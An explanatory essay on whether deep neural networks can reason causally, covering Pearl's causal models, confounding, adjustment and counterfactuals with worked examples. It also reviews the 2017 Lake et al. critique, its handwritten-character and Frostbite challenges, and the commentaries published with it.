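# Can deep learning systems reason causally? The 2017 critique by Lake and colleagues and the evidence since

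## What causal reasoning is and how neural networks learn

Causal reasoning is working out what causes what, such as whether a drug cures a disease, how a price rise will affect sales, or whether a patient would have lived under a different treatment. Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains neural networks, large systems of simple connected units, on data. Current programs that recognise images, play games and write text use it. Researchers disagree about whether such networks can reason causally or only pick up regularities in their data. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, an influential paper by four cognitive scientists (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016), argued that deep networks recognised patterns, while people build causal models of the world and use them to explain, imagine and plan. A journal published the paper in 2017 with replies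 from other researchers, and relevant experiments and proofs have accumulated since.

Much of the dispute depends on what "causal model" and "learning" mean. Both terms have fairly exact technical meanings, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl is largely responsible for that of "causal model".

### Causal graphs and structural causal models

Ordinary statistics deals with association, or which things go together. Causal inference is about what happens when somebody intervenes to change something. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) stress in *Causal Inference* that causal inference requires assumptions that studying associations does not. Researchers usually express these assumptions in a causal graph, a diagram of variables in which an arrow from one to another means that the first directly affects the second.

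*Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues, 2019) provides the running example, a small graph with three variables: age, weekly exercise and heart health. Age affects both exercise and heart health, and exercise affects heart health. Age is therefore a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. If exercise did nothing for the heart, people who exercise would still have healthier hearts on average, because they tend to be younger.

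A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, giving its value from its direct causes and a random term. Pearl (2010), in *The Foundations of Causal Inference*, illustrates this with a disease of severity x and a symptom of severity y, linked by y = βx + u. The number β is the strength of the effect, and u stands for everything else that influences the symptom, such as genes or living conditions. The arrow in the graph shows that the disease causes the symptom and not the reverse, even though the equation can be solved for x. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than drawing one, because an arrow only allows for an influence of some size, while a missing arrow means the influence is zero.

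An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. In the model, this means replacing the equation for X with the constant x, and in the graph, it means erasing every arrow that points into X. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, contrast this with looking at the cases where X happens to equal x. For example, ice cream sales and violent crime rise together because hot weather raises both. Days with low sales therefore have less crime, but shutting the ice cream shops would not reduce crime, because it would remove the link between temperature and sales without changing the weather.

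### Confounding and adjustment in numbers

Suppose that half of a population is young and half is old, and that 80% of the young and 20% of the old exercise. Among the young, the chance of good health is 0.9 with exercise and 0.8 without. Among the old, it is 0.5 with exercise and 0.4 without. For 1,000 people, this gives the following counts.

| Group | People | Healthy | Share healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
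| Young, exercise | 400 | 360 | 0.9 |
| Young, no exercise | 100 | 80 | 0.8 |
| Old, exercise | 100 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Old, no exercise | 400 | 160 | 0.4 |

Of the 500 people who exercise, 410 (82%) are healthy, compared with 240 (48%) of the 500 who do not exercise. A newspaper might well report that exercise raises the chance of good health by 34 percentage points.

If everyone were made to exercise, the 500 young people would have a 0.9 chance of good health and the 500 old people a 0.5 chance, so 450 + 250 = 700 would be healthy. If nobody exercised, 400 + 200 = 600 would be healthy. Exercise therefore raises the chance of good health by 0.1, from 0.6 to 0.7. The other 0.24 of the observed gap comes from age.

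The calculation is an instance of the adjustment formula. Writing H for good health, E for exercise and A for age,

P(H | do(E)) = sum over A of P(H | E, A) P(A).

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell derive it by asking what an intervention leaves alone. Making people exercise changes nobody's age, so P(A) stays as it was. Nor does it change how the heart responds to a given combination of age and exercise, so P(H | E, A) stays too. What disappears is the connection between age and exercise: once everyone exercises, the exercisers have the same mix of ages as the whole population. The observed share, by contrast, is

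P(H | E) = sum over A of P(H | E, A) P(A | E).

Only the weights differ. The young have a weight of 0.8 in the observed share for exercisers, because four in five exercisers are young, and a weight of 0.5 in the formula for the intervention.

Adjusting for a third variable is not always correct. The same counts in the table could describe fit and unfit people instead of young and old people, with exercise making people fit. The arrow would then run from exercise to fitness, nothing would confound exercise and health, and the entire gap of 0.34 would be the effect of exercise. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell give a similar example of a drug that works partly by changing blood pressure, where adjusting for blood pressure gives the wrong answer. An analyst cannot tell which case applies from the numbers alone and needs the graph. Inferring the graph from data is a separate and harder task called causal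 discovery.

The formula also requires data on age. Pearl calls an effect "identifiable" if the available data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. In the exercise graph, the effect is identifiable if the records include age but not if they omit it, however many people they cover. An experiment can find the effect without data on age. Deciding by coin toss who exercises removes the arrow from age to exercise in reality, so a plain comparison of the two groups gives the right answer.

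### The three levels and the steps of a counterfactual

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels. Association concerns what goes with what, as when a doctor asks what a symptom indicates about a disease. Intervention concerns what happens if we act, as when I ask whether my headache will go if I take aspirin. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular case had something been different, as when my headache has gone and I ask whether it would have gone without the aspirin. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes the upper two levels by direction, since questions about interventions look forward and counterfactual questions look back at past events. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations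 of Causal Inference*, prove that each level needs more knowledge than the one before.

They also give an example in which the levels pull apart sharply. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Nearly all of the resistant patients, and none of the others, show a certain symptom, and doctors prescribe a drug to nine in ten patients who have the symptom and to one in ten who lack it. The drug saves every resistant patient and kills every other one. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the rest survive. Each level then gives its own verdict:

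- Among patients who took the drug 74% survived, against 32% of those who did not, so the drug looks excellent.
- Giving it to everyone would save only the resistant quarter, or 25%, while withholding it from everyone would save 40%.
- Of the patients who went without the drug and died, about 2% would have lived had they taken it.

The drug looks good in the records only because doctors mostly gave it to people who were likely to survive anyway.

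Experiments can answer the middle kind of question but are not enough to answer the last. In the exercise example, suppose that 40 of 100 old people who do not exercise are healthy, and that an experiment shows 50 would be healthy if all 100 exercised. We can't work out from this the chance that one of the 60 unhealthy people would have been healthy with exercise. If exercise harms nobody and helps ten of the 60, the chance is 17%. If it would harm all 40 healthy people and help 50 of the 60, the chance is 83%. The second case is biologically far-fetched, but the experimental results would be the same in both.

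If the equations are known, the uncertainty can disappear. In *Structural counterfactuals*, Pearl (2013) describes a procedure with three steps: abduction, which infers the random term from what actually happened; action, which changes the cause; and prediction, which recomputes the outcome. For example, a model might be Y = X + u, where u is random with an average of zero. In one case, X was 5 and Y was 5.2. What would Y have been if X had been −5?

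1. Infer the random term. Since 5.2 = 5 + u, u was 0.2.
2. Change the cause by replacing the value of X with −5, keeping u as it was.
3. Recompute. Y would have been −5 + 0.2 = −4.8.

A forecast for a new case with X set to −5 would be −5, because nothing is known about that case's random term. The small difference between −5 and −4.8 makes the question counterfactual, and Dasgupta and colleagues relied on such differences when they tested trained agents on all three levels. In the exercise example, one would use a particular woman's age, habits and health to infer how strong her heart is for reasons the model leaves out, then recompute her health with more exercise.

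### How networks learn

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the total and passes the result on. A network is deep if it has at least one layer between input and output, though many have dozens. Before training, the weights are more or less random, and so is the output.

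Engineers train the network by gradient descent. They choose a measure of error, compute how the error would change if each weight were slightly larger or smaller (the gradient), and move every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. For example, suppose a network has a single weight w, and its output is w times the input. If the input is 2, the desired output is 6 and w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The gradient is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so the error falls as w rises. With a step size of 0.1, w goes up by 1.6 to 2.6, the output becomes 5.2 and the squared error drops to 0.64. Further steps bring w close to 3. In a deep network, backpropagation is the standard method of computing the gradient for all the weights.

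Nothing in this procedure refers to causes. Suppose an engineer trains a network on the exercise records without the age column. Gradient descent will push its prediction for people who exercise towards 0.82, which minimizes squared error. That prediction will be right for new people from the same population, but wrong for a town that makes everybody exercise, where the true figure is 0.7. This is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained in and those it is used in. Training on more records of the same sort would only bring the prediction closer to 0.82.

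Not all training uses fixed records. In reinforcement learning, a system takes actions and receives rewards, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Model-free reinforcement learning does this by trial and error, without being given or explicitly building a model of the environment, while model-based reinforcement learning learns such a model and plans with it. In their table of the three levels, Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning at the level of intervention and learning from fixed data at the level of association. A system that can set people's exercise levels and observe the effects on their health receives a kind of data that fixed records don't contain. Such a system may or may not learn a causal model. Model-free learning doesn't build a model explicitly, but one might still form inside the network during training.

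Meta-learning, which Lake and colleagues call learning-to-learn, means training a network on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. Dasgupta and colleagues describe it as two loops. In the outer loop, training slowly adjusts the network's weights over many tasks. In the inner loop, the network works on one new task and stores what it learns in the changing activity of its units, so it can keep learning even after engineers freeze the weights. The inner learning procedure can differ from the outer one. For example, a network trained by trial and error on thousands of small causal puzzles could in principle learn to solve new puzzles by a different method.

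A generative model specifies a probability distribution over the data, so one can draw new examples from it. A model that can produce new handwritten letters is generative, while a network that only labels letters is not. Some generative models are also causal because they build each example in the same order as the real process, for instance stroke by stroke, but many cannot be interpreted this way. Language models are neural networks trained to predict text, which makes them generative models of text. Developers usually train them further to follow instructions and to reason in steps. One cannot infer from this training whether they also contain a world model, meaning an internal representation that predicts how the environment changes, including in response to actions.

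### Three separate questions

A system might read the description of the 1,000 people and, when asked how many would be healthy if everybody exercised, answer "700". People who cite such a result for or against deep learning often fail to distinguish three things it might show.

One question is whether the system answers causal questions correctly. This concerns its behaviour, and researchers can test it with questions whose answers they know. A single correct answer is weak evidence, because the example may have been in the training data. Correct answers on many unfamiliar graphs with misleading correlations built in are much stronger evidence.

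The system could produce "700" from a stored list of questions and answers, without using an internal causal model. If it does use one, its answer should change when the story changes so that exercise makes people fit, and something inside it should correspond to the arrows and change with them. Even then, its answers could be wrong, because a causal model can itself be wrong. Physicians who bled their patients to restore the balance of the humours were reasoning from such a model.

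A further question is whether the system learns as people do. If an analyst types the graph into a statistics program, the program will compute 700 from an explicit causal model, even though it has learned nothing about exercise or anything else. Lake and colleagues care most about this question. They argue that people are distinctive in how much they learn from little data, and they say explicitly that their article has little bearing on AI that isn't meant to resemble human thinking. Part of their criticism would therefore still apply to a network that reasoned perfectly about causes but needed millions of practice problems to learn how. Pearl called the evidence mixed on whether people evaluate counterfactuals by his procedure, so a network that uses a different procedure may still reason as people do.

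## The 2017 argument by Lake and colleagues

When Lake and colleagues wrote their article, deep networks had recently overtaken older methods of recognising objects and speech, and AlphaGo, a program built around such networks, had just beaten one of the world's best players of the board game Go. The four authors accepted these results but doubted that the systems learned or thought as people do. They set out the ingredients they believed were missing, and hoped engineers would add them to neural networks rather than abandon the networks.

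### Pattern recognition and model building

Lake and colleagues distinguish two views of learning. In the first, learning is pattern recognition. The learner finds the features shared by images with the same label, or by high-scoring situations in a game, and uses them to label the next image or choose the next move. Babylonian astronomers, for example, could predict eclipses from long records of earlier ones without knowing what causes an eclipse. In the second, learning is building a model of how the world works, which the learner can use to explain what happened, imagine what could have happened instead and plan what to do. Lake and colleagues hold that human thought is fundamentally model building, with pattern recognition in a supporting role.

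Lake and colleagues argue mainly from what people can do with a concept once they have learned it. Someone who sees a single picture of an unfamiliar two-wheeled vehicle can pick out others like it, sketch a new one, name its parts and imagine variations. An image classifier can only pick out other examples of the vehicle, usually after training on hundreds of images.

Neural networks can fall on either side of this distinction. Lake and colleagues say that some neural network research of the 1980s was closer to model building, while the large image classifiers of the 2010s were purer cases of pattern recognition. They criticize what the networks of their own time had learned and how they had learned it.

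### What children start with

Some of the missing ingredients are abilities that appear early in life, before a child learns to read or play a video game. Lake and colleagues call these abilities "start-up software".

One is intuitive physics. By two months, or perhaps earlier, infants expect objects to persist, move along smooth paths, hold together and not pass through one another. Lake and colleagues favour the hypothesis that people judge physical scenes by mentally running something like a video game's physics software. To judge whether a tower of wooden blocks will fall, a person would simulate a rough mental copy of it. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum found in 2013 that such simulations closely matched adults' predictions about these towers. The same simulation can answer questions about interventions, such as what would happen if two blocks were glued together, the wood were replaced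 with lead or the table were bumped. A system that has only learned which towers look unstable might need new training for each question.

The other is intuitive psychology, the understanding that people and animals have goals and beliefs. Suppose A is moving towards a box and B gets in the way. A simple rule, "whoever blocks another is bad", gives the natural verdict that B is bad. But if the box contains something harmful that A doesn't know about, B is helping. If A knows about the harm and wants the box anyway, B is being paternalistic. The rule needs a new exception for each case, whereas an observer who works out what A and B want and believe needs none. Such an observer can also learn by watching. A novice who sees an expert player avoid the birds in a game can infer that birds are dangerous without ever seeing one kill the player's character. Lake and colleagues concede that human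 psychological reasoning might rely only on simple cues, in which case they would expect deep networks to do well at it.

They also discuss a serious attempt to learn physical judgement without simulation. Lerer, Gross and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Physical Intuition of Block Towers by Example*, used a game engine to generate 180,000 towers of two to four cubes and held back about 12,000 for testing. They trained a network called PhysNet to predict, from one image, whether a tower would fall and where the blocks would go. PhysNet correctly classified 89.1% of the simulated test towers, better than the best of ten human subjects. On photographs of real towers, its accuracy was 66.7%, about the same as the human subjects'.

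Lake and colleagues were impressed, but they pointed out that PhysNet needed 100,000 to 200,000 scenes to learn "a single task" on a narrow range of towers. People need far less practice for any one such task and can answer many new questions with none, although they have years of experience handling objects. Calling it a single task is a little ungenerous, since PhysNet also predicted the paths of the falling blocks. And when Lerer and colleagues left all four-block towers, or all three-block towers, out of the training data, their networks still judged the missing kind about as well as people did. However, nobody had tested PhysNet on questions about glue or lead, so the claim that it would fail on them was inferred from its design.

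It is also unclear how closely the network's judgements resembled human ones. Lerer and colleagues found that PhysNet's confidence correlated fairly highly with people's (0.69 on real towers and 0.45 on simulated ones). *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Generative Neural Networks* (2023) cites a later comparison that found such networks were more accurate than humans but understood physics differently.

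Lerer and colleagues also trained two versions of another network, GoogLeNet, one of which had already been trained on ordinary photographs. Both got 86.5% right on simulated towers, but on real ones the version trained on photographs got 69.0% right and the other 59.2%. Prior experience helped with real towers, as Lake and colleagues would expect, and in this case the network got it from data.

### Parts, causes and earlier learning

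Lake and colleagues then propose three further ingredients to explain how people learn new models so quickly. Compositionality lets a learner represent a new vehicle as a combination of wheels, a platform and handlebars, all familiar from other vehicles. Learning-to-learn supplies those parts, along with a sense of how much vehicles of one kind tend to vary, which no single example could show. Causality determines which combinations make sense. Wings, feathers and flight go together because of an underlying cause. People associate "flammable" more closely with wood than with money, though both burn, because of how they use each.

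Lake and colleagues thought that these ingredients depend on one another. Training on many related tasks was already common in deep learning, but they doubted that more of it would produce human-like flexibility unless the system stored what it learned as reusable parts with causal relations between them. They differed most clearly on this point from researchers who expected more data and more varied tasks to be enough.

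Lake and colleagues define causal models as generative models that "resemble, at an abstract level, how the data are actually generated", which is not quite the same as Pearl's definition. The resemblance is a matter of degree. A network that turns random numbers into the pixels of a digit may produce convincing digits, but its steps have little in common with writing. A program that moves a simulated pen is closer to writing, and a model that included the muscles of the hand would be closer still. In a game, a causal model represents how one situation leads to the next, including through the player's actions.

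In Pearl's framework, by contrast, a model is causal because it specifies which equation an intervention replaces and which ones stay the same. A structural causal model with all its arrows reversed is false, but it is still a structural causal model. Lake and colleagues' definition requires a causal model to resemble the real process, but it includes no rule for interventions and no account of when data are sufficient to identify an effect.

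The two ideas overlap, because one can change a single step of a pen-stroke program and see how the letter would change. But a system could be good at one and poor at the other. For example, a system that draws letters well might not be able to separate the effect of exercise from the effect of age. Neither of Lake and colleagues' two challenges tests for confounding, so their evidence bears only indirectly on whether networks can tell causes from correlations.

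### The Characters Challenge

The first challenge is to learn a new handwritten character from one example, as people can. It comes from earlier work by two of the authors. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, had paid people online to copy 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, and had recorded their pen movements as well as the finished images. They called the collection Omniglot. They also built a system, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), that represents each character as a small program for drawing it. BPL invents a character as follows:

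1. It picks a number of strokes, and a number of simple movements for each stroke, in roughly the proportions found in real alphabets.
2. It picks each movement from a learned library of up to 1,250, with each choice depending on the one before. Right angles and repeated curves are therefore common.
3. It picks where each stroke begins: at the start of an earlier stroke, at its end, somewhere along it, or independently of it.
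4. To draw an example, it runs the program with small random changes in shape and position, then lays down ink.

The first three steps define the character and the last produces one drawing of it. The probability of the whole is therefore a product:

P(character, drawing, image) = P(character) × P(drawing | character) × P(image | drawing).

To recognize a character, BPL runs this process in reverse. It thins the ink in the image to a skeleton, traces it with a simulated pen in up to 150 ways and keeps the five most probable programs. To compare a second image, it adjusts those programs to fit and calculates how probable they make that image. Suppose the first image is a T, drawn as a horizontal bar with a vertical one hanging from its middle. Another T with a longer stem needs only a small adjustment and scores well, but an L scores badly because the second bar would have to start somewhere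 else.

In the main test, 40 people saw one image of an unfamiliar character and had to find the same character among 20 drawn by somebody else. Guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. The researchers gave machines the same test after training them on either 30 other alphabets or five, and tried two different sets of five.

| | Errors after 30 alphabets | Errors after 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
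| BPL | 3.3% | 4.3% and 4.0% |
| Siamese network (trained to compare pairs) | 8.0% | no result |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 13.5% | 24.0% and 22.3% |

People had an error rate of 4.5% without being given any alphabets beforehand. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, were then the standard tool for vision. In the 2017 article, Lake and colleagues summarise the five-alphabet results as an error rate of 23% for the best networks and 4% for people. They consider five alphabets the fairer comparison because most people know only one or two and have probably seen a few hundred character-like shapes at most.

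BPL could also draw new examples of a character. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum showed judges nine examples drawn by people and nine drawn by BPL. The judges identified BPL's set 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

These results are striking for 2015, but they are weaker evidence about causality than they first appear. One reason is that the 23% error rate comes from the ordinary network. Nobody had reported a five-alphabet result for the stronger Siamese network, but informal experiments by one of the researchers suggested that its error rate might be up to double its earlier one, or about 16%. At that rate, the networks would still be well behind people, but by a smaller margin.

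A more serious difficulty is that BPL learned from recordings of pen movements, while the networks saw only images. People can draw the same image in different ways. A plus sign, for example, could be two crossing lines or four short ones that meet in the middle. BPL therefore had information about the causal process that the networks lacked. Its designers also built in the idea that characters consist of strokes. They acknowledge that the causal representations were "prewired", though they suggest that a future system might learn them.

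The experiments also don't isolate causality as the reason for BPL's success. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum disabled the other two ingredients one at a time. Errors rose to 14.0% without compositionality and to 11.0% without what BPL had learned about variation between drawings. They ran no equivalent recognition test without the causal ingredient. Their closest test used short films of characters being drawn, and judges spotted the machine 59% of the time. This rose to 71% when the researchers scrambled the order and direction of the machine's strokes. Getting the causal process right therefore made BPL's drawing look more human, but the test didn't measure whether it also reduced recognition errors.

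### The Frostbite Challenge

The second challenge is Frostbite, a 1983 video game in which the player hops between moving ice floes. Landing on a white floe turns it blue and adds a block to an igloo, and the player must finish the igloo and get inside before time runs out. Fish are worth extra points, while birds, bears and cold water are hazards. A good player has to plan several jumps ahead.

In 2015, Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind trained their deep Q-network (DQN) on 49 Atari games, including Frostbite. The DQN used model-free reinforcement learning and received only the screen and the score. It equalled or beat human-level play on 29 of the games, but failed to do so on Frostbite. Lake and colleagues estimated that it played Frostbite for 924 hours, or about 38 days, and went over each frame about eight more times on average. It scored less than 10% of what a professional games tester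 achieved after about two hours of practice.

Later versions did much better. One that was better at choosing which experiences to replay reached 83% of the professional's score, and one that also shared parameters more efficiently reached 96%. They still learned slowly. The first scored below 3.5% after two hours, 19% after 116 hours and 46% after 231 hours, while random play scores about 1.5%.

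For comparison, Ullman and Tenenbaum played the game after watching two minutes of expert play on YouTube. The professional had averaged 4,335 points over 30 sessions. Ullman scored 3,520 after about five minutes of play, 3,510 after ten and 7,810 after fifteen. Tenenbaum scored 4,060 after about five minutes and 6,710 within twenty.

This is very thin experimental evidence. Two players who knew what they hoped to show reported a handful of single sessions and compared them with somebody else's average. But other evidence soon supported the central observation that people pick up such games in minutes. *Human Learning in Atari* (Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues, 2017) tested people recruited online and also found that they learned in minutes what took the best artificial agents hundreds of hours. Tenenbaum and Gershman co-wrote that study too.

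The final scores are much weaker evidence than the learning speeds. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015) reports that adding a form of memory to the DQN raised its Frostbite score from 328 points to 2,875. Neither that change nor the ones behind the 83% and 96% results gave the system an explicit causal model of the game, so the original low score must have been due partly to engineering. The contest over scores ended years ago, when *Agent57* (2020) described an agent that beat the human benchmark on the standard set of Atari games.

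Lake and colleagues emphasize flexibility at least as much. They list new goals that a person who knows Frostbite could take on immediately, such as getting the lowest possible score, finishing each level at the last possible moment, touching every floe exactly once, or beating a friend by only a little to avoid embarrassing them. The DQN learns to estimate the total future score for each action in each situation, assuming good play afterward. If the goal becomes a low score, the high estimate for jumping on a white floe is no longer a useful guide. But the jump still turns the floe blue and adds a block to the igloo, and a player who knows this can plan for either goal.

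Lake and colleagues expected that changing the goals, or even the colours of the objects, would be devastating for a DQN without retraining. They reported no test of this, and they described their claim that competent human players could switch with little or no learning as a conjecture. The prediction about goals hardly needs a test, because the DQN's only input is the screen and there is no way to tell it that the goal has changed. This is a limitation of the DQN, but it is little evidence about networks that receive a goal as part of their input.

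The difference in practice was similar in Go. AlphaGo learned from something like 100 million games, while Lee Sedol, the champion it beat, had probably played about 50,000. Lake and colleagues add that a skilled human player could adapt to a larger board, a board with holes in it or a rule that the first capture wins, whereas AlphaGo would need reprogramming and retraining. AlphaGo did plan, by combining its networks with a search through possible future moves, but its programmers had given it the rules of Go. So using a model doesn't by itself make a system learn quickly or adapt to new rules.

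### The objection from prior experience

Lake and colleagues answered several objections in the article itself, before any replies were published. The most important is that it is unfair to compare a person with the DQN on Frostbite. An adult new to Frostbite has played other games and has spent decades among objects that fall, float and collide, while the DQN starts with no prior experience. One reviewer of an early draft suggested that the two are solving different tasks.

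Lake and colleagues agree, and say that this is their point. People never start from scratch, "and that is the secret to their success", so a theory of human learning has to explain what prior knowledge people have and how they use it. The reply is fair, since their subject is human-like learning, but it means that the gap between 924 hours and two establishes only that a network without prior knowledge learns slowly. A network with plenty of relevant experience might learn quickly, and the useful part of human experience might not take the form of causal models.

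Lake and colleagues had a little evidence on networks with prior experience. A system called Actor-Mimic first learned 13 Atari games by imitating expert networks, though this is far less experience than a person gains in childhood. After one or two million frames of a new game, it could reach scores that might otherwise have taken four or five million. But a million frames is more than four and a half hours of play, and Lake and colleagues found "anecdotally" that people needed a few minutes.

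Lake and colleagues take no position on whether the ingredients come from evolution, learning in infancy, or both. They expect future networks to look very different and suggest that these networks may acquire intuitive physics, theory of mind and causal reasoning, either because engineers build in more structure or because the networks learn it from related tasks.

Lake and colleagues are more doubtful about some researchers' hope that bigger datasets, richer tasks and more computing power would be enough. They consider this approach worth exploring but perhaps unrealistic. They argue that evolution had millions of years to try out different brain structures, while gradient descent only adjusts the weights within a structure that engineers have already chosen. They suggest that it might therefore never produce the right representations, "regardless of how much training data are available",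 but they give no proof of this.

Lake and colleagues answer two other objections more briefly. Some people thought that theories of intelligence should start from neural networks because brains are made of neurons. Lake and colleagues reply that neuroscience does not yet constrain theories very tightly, and that backpropagation is useful even though it has no known mechanism in the brain. Others asked why language was nearly absent from the article. The reply is that children have intuitive physics and psychology before they master language, and that language builds on them. The claim that machines lagged strikingly behind people in language has dated more than anything else in the article, since language models now write and converse fluently. Anyone who holds that language comes last must explain how these models learned it without a child's early development.

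### Claims open to later tests

Some of the article's claims are easy to test experimentally. A fair test of the claim about learning speed would give a network broad experience first and then count how many examples it needs to learn a new task. A test of the claim about flexibility could change the goal, the colours or the rules after training and check whether the network adapts. For physics, Lake and colleagues propose a test of their own. If a network has learned something like Newtonian mechanics from balls bouncing in a box, it should also work with different numbers of balls, objects of other shapes and boxes tilted at new angles.

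The claim that the ingredients are necessary is harder to test, partly because Lake and colleagues leave open where the ingredients come from. If an ordinary network, after enough training, learned new games as fast as people do, it might not have needed causal models, but it could equally have formed them during training. In the second case, Lake and colleagues would be right that intelligence requires causal models but too pessimistic about how hard they are to acquire. Researchers couldn't tell which had happened from the network's behaviour alone, so they would have to look inside it.

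Even if a system with the ingredients built in succeeded, that would not settle the matter either. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, again including Tenenbaum and Gershman, later built such a system to play games, described in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021). Its success can show that explicit models are sufficient for fast learning in those games, but other methods might also work. The doubt about gradient descent is easier to refute, because a single network that acquired these representations through ordinary training would be enough.

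## The replies published with the argument, and the authors' answer

The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed 27 short commentaries with the 2017 article, followed by a response from the four authors. Few commentators rejected the list of ingredients, and Lake and colleagues quoted several who endorsed it. The commentators mostly argued about where the ingredients should come from, whether people think with causal models, and what else belonged on the list.

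### Where the ingredients should come from

One of the most important replies came from DeepMind, the company that built the DQN and AlphaGo. In *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves*, Botvinick, Barrett and 17 colleagues (2017) accept the ingredients Lake and colleagues propose and agree that human-like thought depends on rich internal models. But they want agents to learn those models themselves, with as little hand-engineering as possible. They argue that physics and psychology are unusual because engineers can already use mature sciences to decide what to build in. Nobody has a comparable theory of conversation, Japanese cuisine or ice skating. Even playing Frostbite draws on knowledge of igloos, polar bears, cold water and the conventions of video games.

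Botvinick and colleagues also defend a rival to the program BPL, a deep generative network that Rezende and colleagues described in 2016. The network could draw plausible new versions of a character after seeing it once, but Lake and colleagues had objected that it needed extensive pretraining. Botvinick and colleagues reply that BPL depends on "the human designer's own 'pretraining'", because its designers drew on long experience when they decided to represent characters as pen strokes. Rezende's network also worked on images of faces without any change to its design, while BPL can only handle things made of strokes.

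This complaint about the comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that a network could learn from images alone everything BPL knew. Botvinick and colleagues claim only that Rezende's network went "a significant distance" towards meeting the Characters Challenge.

The two groups were closer than this exchange suggests, because the DeepMind researchers were willing to build in assumptions that were general enough. Convolutional networks already have a built-in assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in an image. Another DeepMind network was built on the assumption that a scene consists of objects and relations between them, and it learned the rest from data. It could then predict motion in systems with a different number of objects from those it was trained on, one of the tests Lake and colleagues had proposed.

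Hansen, Lampinen and colleagues, in *Building on prior knowledge without building it in*, go further and doubt that a learner needs built-in compositional knowledge at all. They argue that such knowledge makes a system less sensitive to context and commits it to searching through combinations of parts, which becomes impractical outside a narrow domain like handwriting. They add that evolution cannot have supplied knowledge of writing, because writing is a recent invention.

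They agree that the DQN, which started every game from scratch, learned quite unlike a person. They propose training networks on many partly related tasks. A chess student predicts the opponent's moves, explains positions and hears from a teacher why a capture worked, and so learns far more from each game than a network that is told only who won. They cite a translation network that was trained on several pairs of languages and could then translate between a pair it had not been trained on.

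Hansen and colleagues expected meta-learning to make this work on a larger scale. They suggested training on everyday tasks such as following written instructions, responding to a teacher's comments and explaining one's behaviour convincingly. This was speculative in 2017, but developers now train language models on much the same tasks.

Kriegeskorte and Mok (2017), in *Building machines that adapt and compute like brains*, write that networks need a lot of data because they start from scratch. Models like BPL need a realistically small amount of data but an unrealistically large amount of computation, so they may not scale to complex problems. Another commentator, the psychologist Richard Cooper, thought it unreasonable to criticize networks for learning slowly before anyone had trained one on a child's broad, cumulative experience.

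Elizabeth Spelke, who studies infants, and Joseph Blass took the opposite side. Animals raised under controlled conditions can keep track of a hidden object the first time they meet one. Spelke and Blass find this unsurprising, since most animals have to get some things right at the first attempt, such as telling solid ground from a teetering rock. They conclude that a system whose structure comes from massive amounts of data cannot plausibly explain how any animal begins to learn. These findings are good evidence about where animals get their knowledge, but they don't rule out that a network could reach similar knowledge by a much longer route.

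George (2017), in *What can the brain teach us about building artificial intelligence?*, adds a reason to expect the longer route to be hard. Evolution worked with proteins and cells, which already obey the laws of physics, so its materials had assumptions about the world built in. A computer search lacks these assumptions, which is a problem for researchers who hoped to avoid building any in by imitating evolution. George recommends looking to the brain for assumptions specific enough to make learning fast and general enough to keep it versatile.

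Lake and colleagues replied that some critics had accused them of too much "nature" and others of too little. They repeated that they had deliberately not taken a side, and took the fact that the ingredients appear early in children as a sign that AI systems would benefit from them too. This answer is consistent, but it does not address the worry about cuisine and ice skating, because engineers can supply knowledge by hand only if someone can write it down.

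### Whether people think with causal models

Other commentators questioned the account of human thought itself. Davis and Marcus (2017), in *Causal generative models are just a start*, agree that complex reasoning needs rich models but object to treating a model as a simulation of how something came about. People recognize a cat, a cartoon of a cat, a marble cat and a cloud that happens to look like a cat, though very different processes produced them. Children also recognize letters well before they can write them, so knowledge of pen strokes can hardly be necessary for reading. (They allow that Chinese characters may be an exception, since people memorize these partly by drawing them.)

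In their best example, you are carrying some small creatures in a closed steel box. You know they will stay inside as long as the box stays closed. A physics engine would need the shape of the box, the position of each creature and a theory of how the creatures move, but a person only needs to know that the creatures can't get through the steel.

Davis and Marcus also point out that simulation is sometimes too accurate to be a good model of people. The software that matched people's judgements of block towers would also simulate a balance beam or a gyroscope accurately, since both are physically simpler. Yet people often misjudge balance beams, and most find gyroscopes baffling.

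These examples are convincing evidence against the idea that all physical reasoning is simulation, but they are less of a problem for causal models in Pearl's sense. Someone who knows that the creatures will stay in the box also knows that opening the lid might let them out, which is knowledge about an intervention. A causal graph can represent this with an arrow from the lid to the escape, without any detail about how the creatures move. Likewise, a neural network could answer such questions correctly, and for the right reason, without anything resembling a physics engine.

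Kenneth Forbus and Dedre Gentner made a similar case for rough, qualitative knowledge. People know that more heat makes water boil sooner without knowing the equations of heat flow. Forbus and Gentner thought people learn quickly by drawing analogies with things they already understand. They reported that simulating this took 10 to 100 relations per example, while the neural networks of the time struggled with one or two. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that language models now reason by analogy at a human level.

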